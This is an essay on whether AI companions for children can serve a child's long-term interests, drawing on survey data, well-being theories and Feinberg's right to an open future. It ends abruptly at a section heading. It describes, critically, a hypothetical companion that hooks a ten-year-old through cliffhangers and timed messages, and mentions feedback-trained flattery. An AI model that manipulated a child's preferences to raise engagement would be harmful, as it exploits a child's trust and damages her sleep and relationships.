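# Whether an AI companion that shapes a child's choices could be aligned with the child's long-term interests

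## AI companions for children and the question they raise

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that remembers a user and keeps up a relationship over many sessions. Most are personas that run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) lists a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and long-term memory as features they often have. Children talk to these products and to ordinary chatbots in much the same way. A program that talks with a child every day has some effect on what the child comes to want, so it isn't enough to ask whether it gives the child what they want.

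An AI companion talks with a child about whatever either of them brings up, and nobody has written down where six months of talk should leave the child. A search engine may keep a log of past queries, but it doesn't follow up on events in the child's life, such as a spelling test. A tutoring program with a fixed syllabus is even less like a companion, because somebody has written down in advance what the pupil should know at the end, and a parent who dislikes the list can object to it. Robb, presenting survey work for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, drew a similar line. Chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with a fictional character all counted as companion use, while using homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions did not. According to AIBM (2025), an American institute for research on boys and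 men, the difference is that designers of companions aim for attachment and not just engagement (how much and how often a person uses a product).

What a company calls its product is a poor guide to whether a child uses it as a companion. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, counted 110 companion platforms but found that relationships with general-purpose tools dominate. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, reports a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, in which 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they use. The most common reason for use was getting advice, and the least common was romance and sex, at around 5%. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, sorts systems by how they behave with a young person rather than by product type, because a general chatbot can become a companion in private. By that test, a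 chatbot with a memory that a child confides in every evening is a companion, even if it is sold as something else.

### How a company makes one

Engineers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The model can then plausibly continue almost any piece of writing, but it has no consistent manner and no particular tendency to be helpful.

Developers use human feedback to shape how a language model replies. Usually, reviewers see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model on those picks to score replies no human has looked at, then adjust the language model until its replies score higher. The score measures what people like at the moment of reading. In *Beyond algorithms*, an essay for UNICEF, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) note that reviewers seem to give higher marks to a model that flatters them a little, and that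 this preference can reinforce a child's unhealthy habits. Nobody at this stage checks how the reader is doing five years later, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The next component is the persona, which is often little more than written instructions specifying a name, a tone of voice, and some likes and dislikes. Memory is added after that. Commonly, the software saves notes from each session and, when the child returns, adds the relevant ones to the language model's input before it replies. The model itself need not change. Two children can get very different companions from the same model because each conversation starts from different notes.

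Those notes do much to create a relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-rely on companion chatbots, uses the term "relational continuity" for the user's sense that past conversations remain available as part of something ongoing. Memory lets a user recognise the companion as the same partner from one session to the next, so it hurts when the companion forgets. Such lapses are fairly common. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites benchmark results in which memory systems have trouble updating stored information and tracking changing preferences. This matters more for children than for most users because children's tastes change so quickly. A companion that noted in March that a boy hates swimming may still be using that note in September, when he has joined the swimming club.

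Last, the company has goals for the product. It can count messages, minutes and return visits, test variants, and keep the ones that raise those counts. Companion apps also start conversations themselves; Vosloo and Aptel mention unprompted messages, images and voice notes. Neugnot-Cerioli compares chatbots with recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video or post, where companies treat likes and watch time as stand-ins for value. If companies apply the same logic to chatbots, they have a reason to make them warmer and more agreeable, which can raise satisfaction and retention in the short run without improving learning or wellbeing in the long run. This analogy doesn't establish how any particular company trains its companion, but the incentive is an ordinary commercial one.

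### How many children use them, and for what

The most detailed current figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), for which the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. They cover AI of every kind, down to the summaries at the top of search results, so they are not a count of companion users. Of all the children, 86% had used AI in some form and 67% had used a chatbot. Among 9- to 12-year-olds the chatbot figure was 58%. The more personal uses looked like this:

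| Share of AI users who have ever used AI for… | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information or advice about health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 57% |
| Advice on decisions about their future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% | 49% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 37% |

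Of the 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% use AI, so roughly three in ten of all American children that age have ever asked it for advice about their future, and a little under a quarter have ever talked to it about their feelings. Only about 15% of users of all ages seek advice about their future at least weekly, though, and about 13% discuss their feelings that often. For a decision about their future, 75% of children would go first to a trusted adult and 5% to a chatbot. To talk about their feelings, 56% would go first to an adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

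AI matters much more to a small group of children than to the average child. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. A quarter of the children who had discussed feelings with AI said it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do, compared with 3% of AI users who had never discussed feelings with it. Common Sense Media notes that one survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonelier children seek out AI.

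Other surveys differ widely on how common the emotional uses are. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 turn to them for company or someone to talk to. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14% of 11- and 12-year-olds in France who use generative AI confide in it. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher share in a survey of 5,500 American students. According to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds of them use chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

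Differences in wording probably explain much of that gap. A child who asks a chatbot for reassurance before a test counts as stressed, but might never say that he uses it for company. KJZZ quotes a 15-year-old who sought such reassurance from ChatGPT before a chemistry exam. Wording may also explain why a second Common Sense survey, which asked about AI in children's free time, produced lower figures for younger children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports use by just under half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and by 36% of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. None of these figures separates out ten-year-olds who talk to the same companion every day. Such children are likely a minority of users, but the question of long-term interests is most pressing for them.

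### Mia

Mia is a hypothetical ten-year-old who talks to her AI companion most evenings. She is lukewarm about reading and will finish a book if there's nothing else to do. She wants to quit the violin, but her parents want her to keep playing. The companion has all of this in its notes because she told it.

The companion could leave Mia's choices alone, answering what she asks and never bringing up books, the violin or itself. It could instead steer her. Version A steers her towards spending more time with it. It breaks off its stories at the exciting part and messages her at half past four, when she'd otherwise be practising the violin. Version B steers her towards reading. It has a note that she likes otters, so it mentions a novel with one in it, and it runs a mystery game in which the next clue is in chapter three. Mia might enjoy both versions equally, and with either one she may well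 want things by the summer that she didn't want at Christmas.

Four terms make the difference between the versions easier to state.

A **preference** is a person's ranking of options at a given time, and it may change later. For example, tonight Mia ranks chatting above drawing and drawing above reading.

A **reward function** is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and developers train an AI system to make that number as large as possible. Version A's reward function might give a point for every minute Mia spends in the app, while version B's might give a point for every page she reads.

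A **policy** is an AI system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For example, version A's policy could include "when Mia says she is bored, offer another episode."

**Alignment** is the match between what an AI system pursues and what it ought to pursue for the people it serves. If the companion ought to pursue Mia's good but instead pursues more minutes of use, it is misaligned, even if its training went exactly to plan.

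The obvious repair, rewarding the companion for giving Mia what she wants, would not distinguish Version A from Version B. Suppose the app asks her every evening whether she enjoyed the session, and the developers train on her answers. Both versions do well, because Version A has led her to want long chats, Version B has led her to want otter novels, and each then supplies what she wants. Developers ordinarily check a system against a fixed target, but here the target is what Mia wants, and the companion's own behaviour helps to change it. Such a change in what a person wants is called a preference shift.

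Most people will still feel that version B is better, but it is hard to explain why without relying on adults' approval of books. Version B also uses its hold on a ten-year-old to change her, and giving her a point per page could just as easily teach her to skim. The violin case is harder to judge, because it isn't even clear which outcome a well-meaning companion should favour.

### Who has a stake

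Mia at ten has the most immediate stake, because it is her evenings that are affected, and childhood is part of a life as well as preparation for the rest of it. The adult she becomes will have to live with the habits she forms and the options she loses now, but nobody can consult that adult yet.

Her parents are responsible for her and have their own hopes for her, including the violin. They may also know less about how she uses AI than they think. Galissaire reports that in the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they use general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. In Britain, Ofcom found that 76% of parents of chatbot users were confident that they know what their child uses chatbots for. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the French result doesn't refute the British parents' confidence,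 but it gives some reason to doubt it.

The company chooses the reward function and makes money from the product. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), a law article that argues against treating in-app advertising as normal, discusses the tension between the intimacy these systems simulate and the business that funds it. A firm that sells advertising has a reason to prefer version A even if no one there wishes Mia harm. Finally, the state has duties towards children and has started to legislate. New York did so in October 2026 with a law that prohibits a list of companion features for minors, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026).

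On many evenings all of these interests coincide, but they differ over the violin. Mia wants to stop playing, and her parents want her to continue. As an adult, Mia might be grateful that someone kept her at it, or she might resent the lost afternoons. The company is indifferent unless practice reduces the time she spends with the companion.

Mia's long-term interests are whatever makes her whole life go well, including her childhood, whether or not she wants it now. Asking whether her companion could be aligned with those interests raises three questions, which can have different answers.

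Is there a standard for what is good for Mia that the companion could be aligned with? It would have to be something other than her present preferences, her parents' plans, or whatever the companion could lead her to approve of later.

If such a standard exists, could a companion learn and follow it? It would have to learn from what a ten-year-old says and does, much of it in response to the companion itself. Training would also have to produce a policy that keeps to the standard, even though minutes or pages are much easier to count.

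Another question is whether the companion may steer Mia toward her long-term interests. Even if it could somehow work out that she will be glad at thirty that she kept up the violin, it might still have no right to influence her at ten to bring that about, especially without telling her.

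## What a child's long-term interests are

In philosophy, well-being is what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Cod liver oil may lead to health, but a theory of well-being has to specify whether health is good for a child in itself or only because illness feels bad. Skelton (2018), in *Children and well-being*, also distinguishes well-being from moral merit. A child who devotes herself to other people may lead a morally better life without being any better off.

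Anyone who builds a companion takes a position on what is good for a child, perhaps without noticing. Developers who train it on whether Mia enjoyed the session are assuming that enjoyment is what's good for her. If they reward it for each page she reads, they are assuming that reading is good for her whether or not she likes it. Philosophers developed the three main theories of well-being mostly with adults in mind, and each fits a ten-year-old badly in some respect.

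### Pleasure, desire and lists

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. One advantage is that it can apply the same standard to children and adults, since babies, ten-year-olds and pensioners all feel pleasure. It also easily explains why play and friendship matter. It is less clear whether children do well by this standard. Tomlin (2018), in *The value of childhood*, grants that they take great delight in tiny things but points out that they also sob when someone asks them to put on their shoes.

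The usual objection to hedonism concerns false beliefs. Suppose a woman is happy because she thinks her friends love her, but they don't care about her. A hedonist has to say that her life is going just as well as if they loved her, and most people find that hard to believe. Hedonists reply that evolution or social pressure may have produced this reaction, in which case it is poor evidence. Skelton notes that the intuitions in favour of hedonism may be open to the same suspicion. Mia might enjoy her evenings partly because she thinks the companion misses her while she is at school. If it doesn't, a hedonist must say that those evenings are just as good for her as if it did, so long as she never finds out.

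The desire theory says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The theory is attractive for adults because it lets them judge for themselves what is good for them. But Skelton argues that a child's desires are too few and too shallow to cover everything that matters for her well-being. Mia wants to see an otter and to give up the violin, but she has no desires about her bone density or about whether she will be able to follow an argument when she is twenty. Bagattini and Macleod add in *The Nature of Children's Well-Being* that children often don't understand what they want.

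Judging a child's interests only by whether her desires are satisfied has another, stranger problem when somebody can choose which desires she will have. In *A Child's Right to a Decent Future*, Sparrow (2012) discusses parents who select embryos for their genes. If only satisfied desires counted, parents could improve a child's life by choosing an embryo with genes for a mild compulsion to wash her hands every five minutes, because she could satisfy it all day. Sparrow rightly calls this silly, but version A of Mia's companion does something similar when it uses cliffhangers to create desires that it can then satisfy.

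According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Philosophers' lists for adults tend to include things a child can't have. Aristotle thought that well-being consists in exercising intellectual and moral virtues, and concluded that a boy can't be happy. On his view, people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies that there may be more than one way for a life to go well. A sick child with good prospects is still having a bad time today, and Aristotle's account can't explain that.

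Other philosophers have written lists specifically for children. Skelton compares three.

| Who proposed it | What is good for a child |
|---|---|
| Samantha Brennan | Free imaginative play; relationships with children and adults; contributing to home and community; time outdoors; physical affection; sport; bodily pleasure; music and art; emotional well-being; health |
| Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift | Meeting physical needs; learning to reflect well enough for autonomy; managing emotions and connecting with others; understanding basic morality; enjoying childhood |
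| David Wendler | Meeting biological needs; contentment and freedom from suffering; meaningful relationships with people, animals and projects; pursuing her own hopes and goals |

Objective-list theories fit a ten-year-old much better, but they can count something as good for her even if she doesn't care about it. Music is on Brennan's list, so the violin would do Mia some good even if she never enjoyed it. Many people find it hard to accept that something can make a child better off when it doesn't appeal to her. Sparrow also worries that a child's well-being comes to depend on her parents' ideas about what is objectively good, and gives the example of parents who choose a child for her scientific gifts when she would rather have had a gift for friendship. With an AI companion, a product team that has never met the child could write the list.

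Hybrid theories combine the list with the child's own response. Richard Kraut holds that it is good for a child to take pleasure in developing her mental, social or physical powers. Skelton favours a version in which a child does well when she finds happiness in intellectual activity, valuable relationships and play. This seems about right for version B, where the otter novel does Mia good if she gets some happiness from reading it, but not if she skims it for the clue. The drawback is that, on this view, happiness from anything off the list, such as delight in the sun on her face, does a child no good. A hybrid theorist can concede that pleasure alone, or a listed good alone, is worth a little, but then the theory starts to look like an ordinary list that includes pleasure.

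Skelton doesn't think the dispute matters much in practice, since even hedonists end up recommending friends, play and things to think about. This is reassuring for parents but may be less so for designers of companions, because the agreement depends on pleasure usually coming from such things. A child in a playground can hardly have fun without other children. But a companion that is always cheerful could supply much of the fun on its own, and then it would matter a great deal whether fun or friendship is what is good for the child.

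### The weights change with age

A theory of well-being that suits a toddler won't suit a teenager. Having one theory for children and another for adults wouldn't solve this, because what is good for a person doesn't change overnight. Tomlin compares well-being to a recording studio's mixing desk, with sliders for how much each good matters. Physical health and bodily pleasure start at the top of their range, and autonomy starts at zero. Unstructured play is very high at two and lower by thirteen, when making one's own choices matters more. The sliders keep moving gradually throughout adult life.

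It is hard to say how much autonomy Mia has at ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* reports that philosophers typically doubt whether children under ten have any capacity for autonomy, because their concerns are unstable or they reflect too little. Amy Mullin, whose work the entry describes, uses a less demanding standard, under which a child acts autonomously if she cares steadily about something, can control her impulses and can act on what she cares about. If Mia has wanted for a year to stop playing the violin, that is some evidence that she cares about stopping. A companion that judged what is good for her in the same way at ten and at thirteen would be wrong at one of those ages.

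If the standard shifts every year, it isn't obvious how to compare a good year at eight with a good year at nine, or how to say that a child lost more in one than she gained in the other. Tomlin admits that this technical difficulty is awkward, but he has come to think it may be overstated, since goods without a common measure may still be comparable. Even so, a developer who wants a reward function needs a single number for Mia's whole life, and nothing in the theory of well-being supplies one.

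### Whether childhood is only preparation

Most adults assume that the point of raising a child is to produce a capable adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the broadly Aristotelian conception of childhood. On this conception, a child is an immature human being, as an acorn is an immature oak, and adults owe her whatever she needs to mature. Michael Slote went as far as saying that we discount what happens in childhood, except for its effects on the rest of life, much as we discount dreams.

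Opponents hold that some things are good in childhood even if they lead nowhere. They usually cite unstructured play, plenty of free time, freedom from serious responsibility, and innocence. On their view, if two children grow into equally capable adults but one spent her childhood building dens and the other spent hers doing worksheets, the first had the better childhood, and judging only by the adults they became misses this difference. Gheaus (2015) argues in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society* that such goods affect what adults collectively owe children. In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (2015), Gheaus also finds value in a phase of life in which a person doesn't yet have a settled self and experiments to develop one.

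Sarah Hannan argues instead that childhood is on balance bad for children, because they reason poorly about how to get what they want, have no stable values, live under other people's control and can't meet their own needs. Hannan also doubts some of childhood's supposed advantages. For example, children easily form loving and trusting relationships, but they do so whether or not the other party deserves it. This matters for AI companions because a child may trust a product just as readily. Skelton answers that most of the evils Hannan lists are obstacles to a good life rather than bad in themselves, and gives the example of a boy playing in the sun with a friend, at a game he made up, who stops now and then to speculate about how the Easter Bunny manages his deliveries. It would be odd to pity this boy because he can't cook or earn money.

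Tomlin tests the dispute with two invented cases. Erin takes pills that keep her a child, physically and mentally, until she is 55. Dane takes pills that make him a grown man at 6. Both seem to have been harmed, which is puzzling, because Erin is lucky if childhood is better than adulthood, and Dane is lucky if it is worse. Daniel Weinstock explains this by saying that the two stages complement each other. Childhood is a predicament, but a person comes to hold values of her own by working through it, whereas Dane got his from a pill. Critics reply that the predicament is being new to the world, which an adult body wouldn't cure. Still, Weinstock's explanation would give Mia some claim to work out her own tastes, slowly and clumsily, rather than receive finished ones from a companion that can supply them more efficiently.

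A companion that treated childhood only as preparation would have a reason to fill every idle moment with something useful, such as scales before tea or French vocabulary in the car. *Let Kids Be Kids* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, makes a similar complaint about parents who put children on a professional track in sport or music, where training erodes free time, play and carefreeness. A human coach eventually gets tired and goes home, but a companion could keep going. Even fun activities can crowd out unstructured play. Version B's mystery game is a pleasant way to spend an hour, but Mia hasn't had to think of anything to do because the companion has planned it for her.

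Childhood goods need not always come first. Brennan, who suggests that play, trust and time may be goods unique to children, says parents still need to know how much weight to give them against what serves the adult later. Some failure, for instance, may help a child become resilient, though it is unpleasant at the time. Nobody has established how to weigh childhood goods against later benefits like this one.

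### Feinberg's right to an open future

Because it is hard to say what is good for Mia, it is appealing to leave the question to her later self. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that every child has a right to an open future, which means reaching adulthood with important life choices still available. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes this as an alternative to teaching a child a single worldview. Parents who can't be sure which way of life is best can try to leave their child able to choose.

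Feinberg sorts rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be hit. Only autonomous adults hold others, such as the right to practise the religion they choose, because young children lack the ability to decide for themselves. Children have rights of their own, including a right to food and care from the adults they depend on. Feinberg also describes "rights in trust", which resemble the adult rights of choice, except that others must save them for the child until she is old enough to use them.

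Feinberg points out that people can violate a child's right before the child is able to use it. Someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would violate his right to walk down the pavement, even though he is too young to walk. Each adult right of choice therefore has a corresponding right in trust, and Feinberg calls the whole set the right to an open future. He bases it on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment.

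The standard test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. The Amish, a Christian community that keeps apart from much of modern life, objected to sending their children to high school. The court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, and train them for farming and trades, as Bandman (2001) recounts in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*. Bandman presents it as a case of a 15-year-old who had no say in her own education. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the children's own wishes should count. By Feinberg's reasoning, there is a further problem even if the child is content, because leaving school at fourteen may put medicine or engineering out of her reach before she can exercise an adult's right to choose an occupation.

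The Amish can reply that their upbringing makes one way of life possible as well as ruling out others. Few outsiders manage to join them, and an Amish girl who has spent her teens at a large public high school may find it hard to return. More schooling replaces some options with others. This may be a good trade, but anyone who claims so has to explain what makes it good.

### Millum's objection

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Joseph Millum turns this kind of difficulty into a general objection and distinguishes three readings of the right. On the weak reading, adults must let a child develop the capacity to make her own choices, which hardly anyone disputes. On the moderate reading, they must also leave her a reasonable range of skills and options. On the strong reading, they must give her the most open future possible. Feinberg sometimes used the language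 of the moderate reading, writing of keeping "certain key options" from closing, and sometimes that of the strong reading, writing of giving a child "as many open opportunities as possible".

Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading. The method is to take each right of choice that adults have, look at what it protects, and ask what a child would need in order to do those things later. Nothing in that procedure marks some options as more important than others, so it protects all of them alike. Millum reconstructs the argument behind it roughly as follows:

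1. Adults' rights protect certain choices, and nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
2. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have the same rights.
3. So it will be wrong, without such a justification, to make those choices for her when she is grown up.
4. So it is wrong, without such a justification, to make them for her now.

The last step doesn't follow, because we leave protected choices to adults out of respect for what an autonomous person decides, and a baby hasn't decided anything. In Millum's example, if Amitabh says today that Bailu may have his pen next week, she has permission because his current decision is what counts, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. The example of the severed legs doesn't fix the argument, because cutting them off already violates the baby's present right to an intact body. The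 baby also loses the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing access to some particular walks.

People can wrong a future adult by acting today. Someone who buries a time bomb under a school, for example, violates the rights of the pupils it injures ten years later, including those who weren't born when he buried it. But this helps Feinberg's argument only where the adult will have a right to what she has lost. As an adult, Mia will have a right to choose her work without anyone forbidding it, but that won't entitle her to have every job within reach, just as a right to own property doesn't entitle anybody to a house.

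The strong reading also has results that are hard to accept. If parents had to provide every opportunity that adult rights protect, they would have to pay for their daughter to run a newspaper, since free speech protects running one. If they merely had to avoid closing options, ordinary decisions would violate their children's rights. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptised as infants. He turns down a free baptism, so his daughter can never join. A mother, Shamina, takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons. Neither parent seems to have violated anyone's rights.

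The moderate reading avoids these results, and Millum finds it plausible, but he objects that Feinberg's method contributes nothing to it. Deciding which options make up a reasonable range requires independent reasons about what children are owed, and those reasons could have settled the matter without appealing to an open future. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further and denies that there is any compelling argument for a distinctive right. In his view, any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes.

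Millum points out that adults have no right to have other people leave their preferences alone, which matters more for companions than for schools. A friend may talk me out of drinking whisky by explaining the evidence on cancer, though hypnotising me without my consent would be wrong. If the child's right to an open future consists of adult rights held in trust, it can't forbid people from shaping what a child wants either. A companion could keep all of Mia's options open but shape her so that she only ever wants one of them. This wouldn't violate the right as Feinberg derives it. Anything wrong with it would have to lie in how the companion changed her, or in the damage to her ability to think for herself.

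### What defenders can say

The child's right to an open future had critics before Millum. Claudia Mills questioned Feinberg's idea in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), and Mianna Lotz took up the dispute in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2006). Millum cites their exchange as an example of the real disagreement, which is about the skills and options adults should give children and how far adults may shape their preferences. A long list of options tends to hide what a child loses by keeping them all open. A girl who tries six instruments for a term each still has six options, but she hasn't learned to play any of them.

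Lotz argues that parents have a moderate duty to help provide a range of feasible and valuable options, and to develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and deliberate independently. Developing these abilities partly answers the worry about preferences, since a child who can question what she wants is harder to steer. If the child of atheist parents wants to go to a church meeting, Lotz thinks the open future is a reason to let her. Millum agrees that they should let her go, but says that respect for what she wants now explains why just as well.

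Another defence appeals to the purpose of having rights. A right to choose is worth little to someone with nothing to choose between, so anyone who values autonomy must want children to reach adulthood with real opportunities. Millum accepts this but observes that it reverses the order of the reasoning. The argument starts from which options are valuable and derives the right from them, so we can't use the right to determine which options are valuable.

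Sparrow accepts that consequence and proposes a right to a "decent future", with a reasonable range of opportunities to lead a flourishing life. Sparrow argues that nobody wants to maximise a child's options, because some possible lives are dangerous, corrupting or pointless, and good parents try to close them off. This requires somebody to have a view of human flourishing, which people in a multicultural society disagree about. Sparrow's reply seems the best of the replies, and it grants most of what Millum says.

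A more modest argument for keeping a child's options open doesn't rely on a special right. Nobody knows what Mia will care about at thirty, so closing off large parts of her life on a guess is unwise, just as it is unwise to put all one's savings into one company. But openness has to be weighed against other things worth having, and this argument doesn't establish how much of it a companion should preserve.

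### Mia's violin

The theories alone do little to settle whether Mia should keep practising the violin. If she continues, she keeps the chance of playing in an orchestra and a skill that is much harder to acquire later, but she loses an hour she could have spent at the swimming club or on nothing in particular. Quitting has the reverse effects. Either decision closes some options and opens others, so an instruction to keep her future open isn't enough for the companion to decide which to encourage.

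Counting the options won't help. "Violinist" could be one future or a dozen, depending on whether folk bands, teaching and weddings count separately, and a programmer could get either answer by changing the descriptions. Empowerment, a numerical measure of how many different outcomes a person can bring about by her own actions, is related to the idea of an open future and has the same problem. On the moderate reading, the violin probably isn't something a child must have. Shamina's son lost his music lessons altogether, and few people would say that his mother wronged him.

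The theories of well-being don't give a much clearer answer. A hedonist has to weigh many dull half-hours of practice against pleasures that may never come. The desire theory implies that Mia should stop today, unless the adult she becomes would have wanted her to continue, and what that adult wants will depend partly on the decision. Brennan's list has both music and free play on it but includes no rule for trading one against the other. A hybrid theorist would ask whether Mia finds any satisfaction in playing music, which is at least a question someone could ask her. If the goods of childhood matter, so does the amount of practice, because twenty minutes a day leaves plenty of time for them and three hours doesn't.

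Reading is different because fluent reading is needed for most further study and much of ordinary adult life, and it also gives people pleasure and things to think about. It is therefore in a child's long-term interests on almost any of the accounts. Version B's aim has more behind it than adults' fondness for books, at least until Mia reads with ease. After that, the case for pushing novels is about as strong as the case for pushing the violin, since a love of either is one good thing among many.

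### What a companion must not damage

The accounts don't settle whether Mia should practise or quit, but they largely agree on what would be bad for her either way. Damage to her health, safety or sleep counts against her well-being on every theory, if only because she will feel the effects. So does damage to her developing ability to think, learn and make up her own mind. Even Millum, who rejects the right to an open future, says that parents who brainwashed a child until she couldn't think for herself would wrong her. That ability will also let Mia pursue her desires, find new pleasures and revise other people's lists of what is good for her.

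A child's long-term interests also include her relationships with family and other children. Some form of connection with others appears on all three lists of what is good for children, and a hedonist will want to protect it because it is one of the most dependable sources of happiness. Some free play is in her long-term interests too. People who value childhood for its own sake want children to have it for the good it does them now, and people who see childhood as preparation want it for the skills it teaches. Even Hannan, who thinks childhood is bad for children overall, thinks play is good for them.

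Version A could damage several of these interests just by keeping Mia up until eleven most nights with its cliffhangers. Version B could damage them too, if it always offers another clue when she might otherwise have gone to a friend's house.

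## Whether the adult a child becomes can judge how the child was shaped

Parents who make a child practise often tell her that she will thank them later, and sometimes she does. Mia's parents could judge her companion the same way, by whether Mia at thirty endorses what it did to her at ten. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference or of the way it came about. But by then the companion will have had a hand in what she approves of, and a sceptic can build an argument on that:

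1. A companion serves Mia's long-term interests only if it does so by some standard that it did not itself create.
2. The natural standard is what Mia will endorse as an adult.
3. The companion helps to create the values by which Mia will judge as an adult.
4. So the companion can pass the test by producing an adult who approves.

Suppose Mia uses version A, the one that steers her towards spending more time with it, for years. At thirty she spends her evenings with it and sees few people, and after thinking it over she says the companion is the best thing in her life. Another companion might have produced a Mia who would be appalled by that life, and each Mia would fully approve of the companion that helped shape her.

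### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is plausible because a pupil who writes her own marking scheme proves nothing by getting an A. But the premise is too strict as worded. Good friends change each other's standards, and a woman can sensibly say a friend was good for her even if that friend taught her some of what she values in people. A test is worthless if nobody can fail it, but making failure impossible requires control over the standard, not just some influence on it.

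The second premise appeals to people who don't want to impose their own idea of a good life on Mia. She will have to live with the results, and by thirty she will know more about her life than anyone else does. But Ebels-Duggan points out that even Amish parents want their children to live by values the children themselves endorse, so an open future must involve more than that if it is to be an alternative to teaching a single view of life. An Amish upbringing succeeds only if the children come to live by Amish values of their own accord, and almost any upbringing that works would count as good by the same endorsement test.

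A child could also become different adults, each of whom might approve of the choices that shaped her. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a woman called Mary prefers a cheap health plan if it is the default, but an expensive one if that is the default. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing decisions. Lawyers and policymakers may want to make people better off by those people's own judgment, but this doesn't identify a single best option if people would be happy with their choice either way. Mia may be just as glad if she quits the violin for the swimming club as she would be if she kept playing. This would be true even if she had never had a companion.

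The third premise is true, but it shows only that a companion helps to form Mia's values, as do her parents, teachers, friends and temperament. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if a companion can shape her reliably enough to ensure that, as an adult, she approves of how it shaped her. Nobody knows whether one can, since no AI companion has existed long enough for anyone to follow a child from ten to thirty.

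### Feinberg's answer to the circle

Joel Feinberg, who proposed the right to an open future, ran into the same circularity when he thought about parents. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) describes two forms of it. The first is that an adult needs a self to determine her own life. She can't have made that self on her own, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on back to birth. The second concerns self-fulfilment. Feinberg thought a child's good lay in fulfilling her own interests and talents, but parents who aim at that good partly determine it by deciding which interests to give her. For example, if they turn her into a violinist, playing the violin will fulfil her.

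Feinberg replied that this exaggerates how empty a child is at first. A child already has leanings from heredity and her earliest surroundings, so she plays some part in shaping herself from the start, and her part grows every year. Her adult character results from a long interaction between outside influences and her own earlier selves. Murdoch finds this plausible as a partial picture, but adds that the child's part may shrink if parents discourage her leanings and shut out every influence but their own.

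Feinberg adds that parents should respect a child's early leanings. Millum objects that a lazy child still benefits from exercise, and a shy one from practice with people. That seems right, so Mia's natural leanings can't be the standard for what is good for her. But they still weaken the sceptical argument if they come from somewhere other than the companion, because then her approval at thirty isn't entirely produced by the companion.

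Feinberg's reply depends on the child's share in shaping herself growing as she gets older. With parents it usually does, because the child argues with them, makes friends and leaves home. A companion's influence might grow instead, because by the time Mia is eighteen it could have eight years of notes on what influences her, and she can take it with her when she moves out.

### Goods that don't depend on her approval

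One way to escape the circle is to give up the second premise and judge the companion by what is good for Mia, whether or not she later approves. If version A deprived her of sleep for years and left her without close friends, it harmed her, even though she is content at thirty. Tim Fowler defends a standard of this kind for parents. According to *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl 2025), Fowler thinks that something will influence a child's values in any case, so parents should make sure it is something good. If they hold back, consumer culture may shape those values instead.

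Hohl doubts that parents can rank ways of life so confidently. They can safely put mindless consumerism near the bottom, but people seem unable to settle whether a religious life is better than a secular one. A company would face the same disagreements. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, points out that an appeal to the child's well-being justifies Christian parents in raising her as a Christian only if that really is good for her, or if the evidence indicates that it is. Her parents' belief that it is good for her isn't enough, and a company that sincerely believed in its product would need evidence too.

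Objective goods are enough to answer the sceptic where the theories of well-being largely agree, as they do on health, friendship and the ability to think, but they help much less in the case of the violin.

### Approval that comes from having few options

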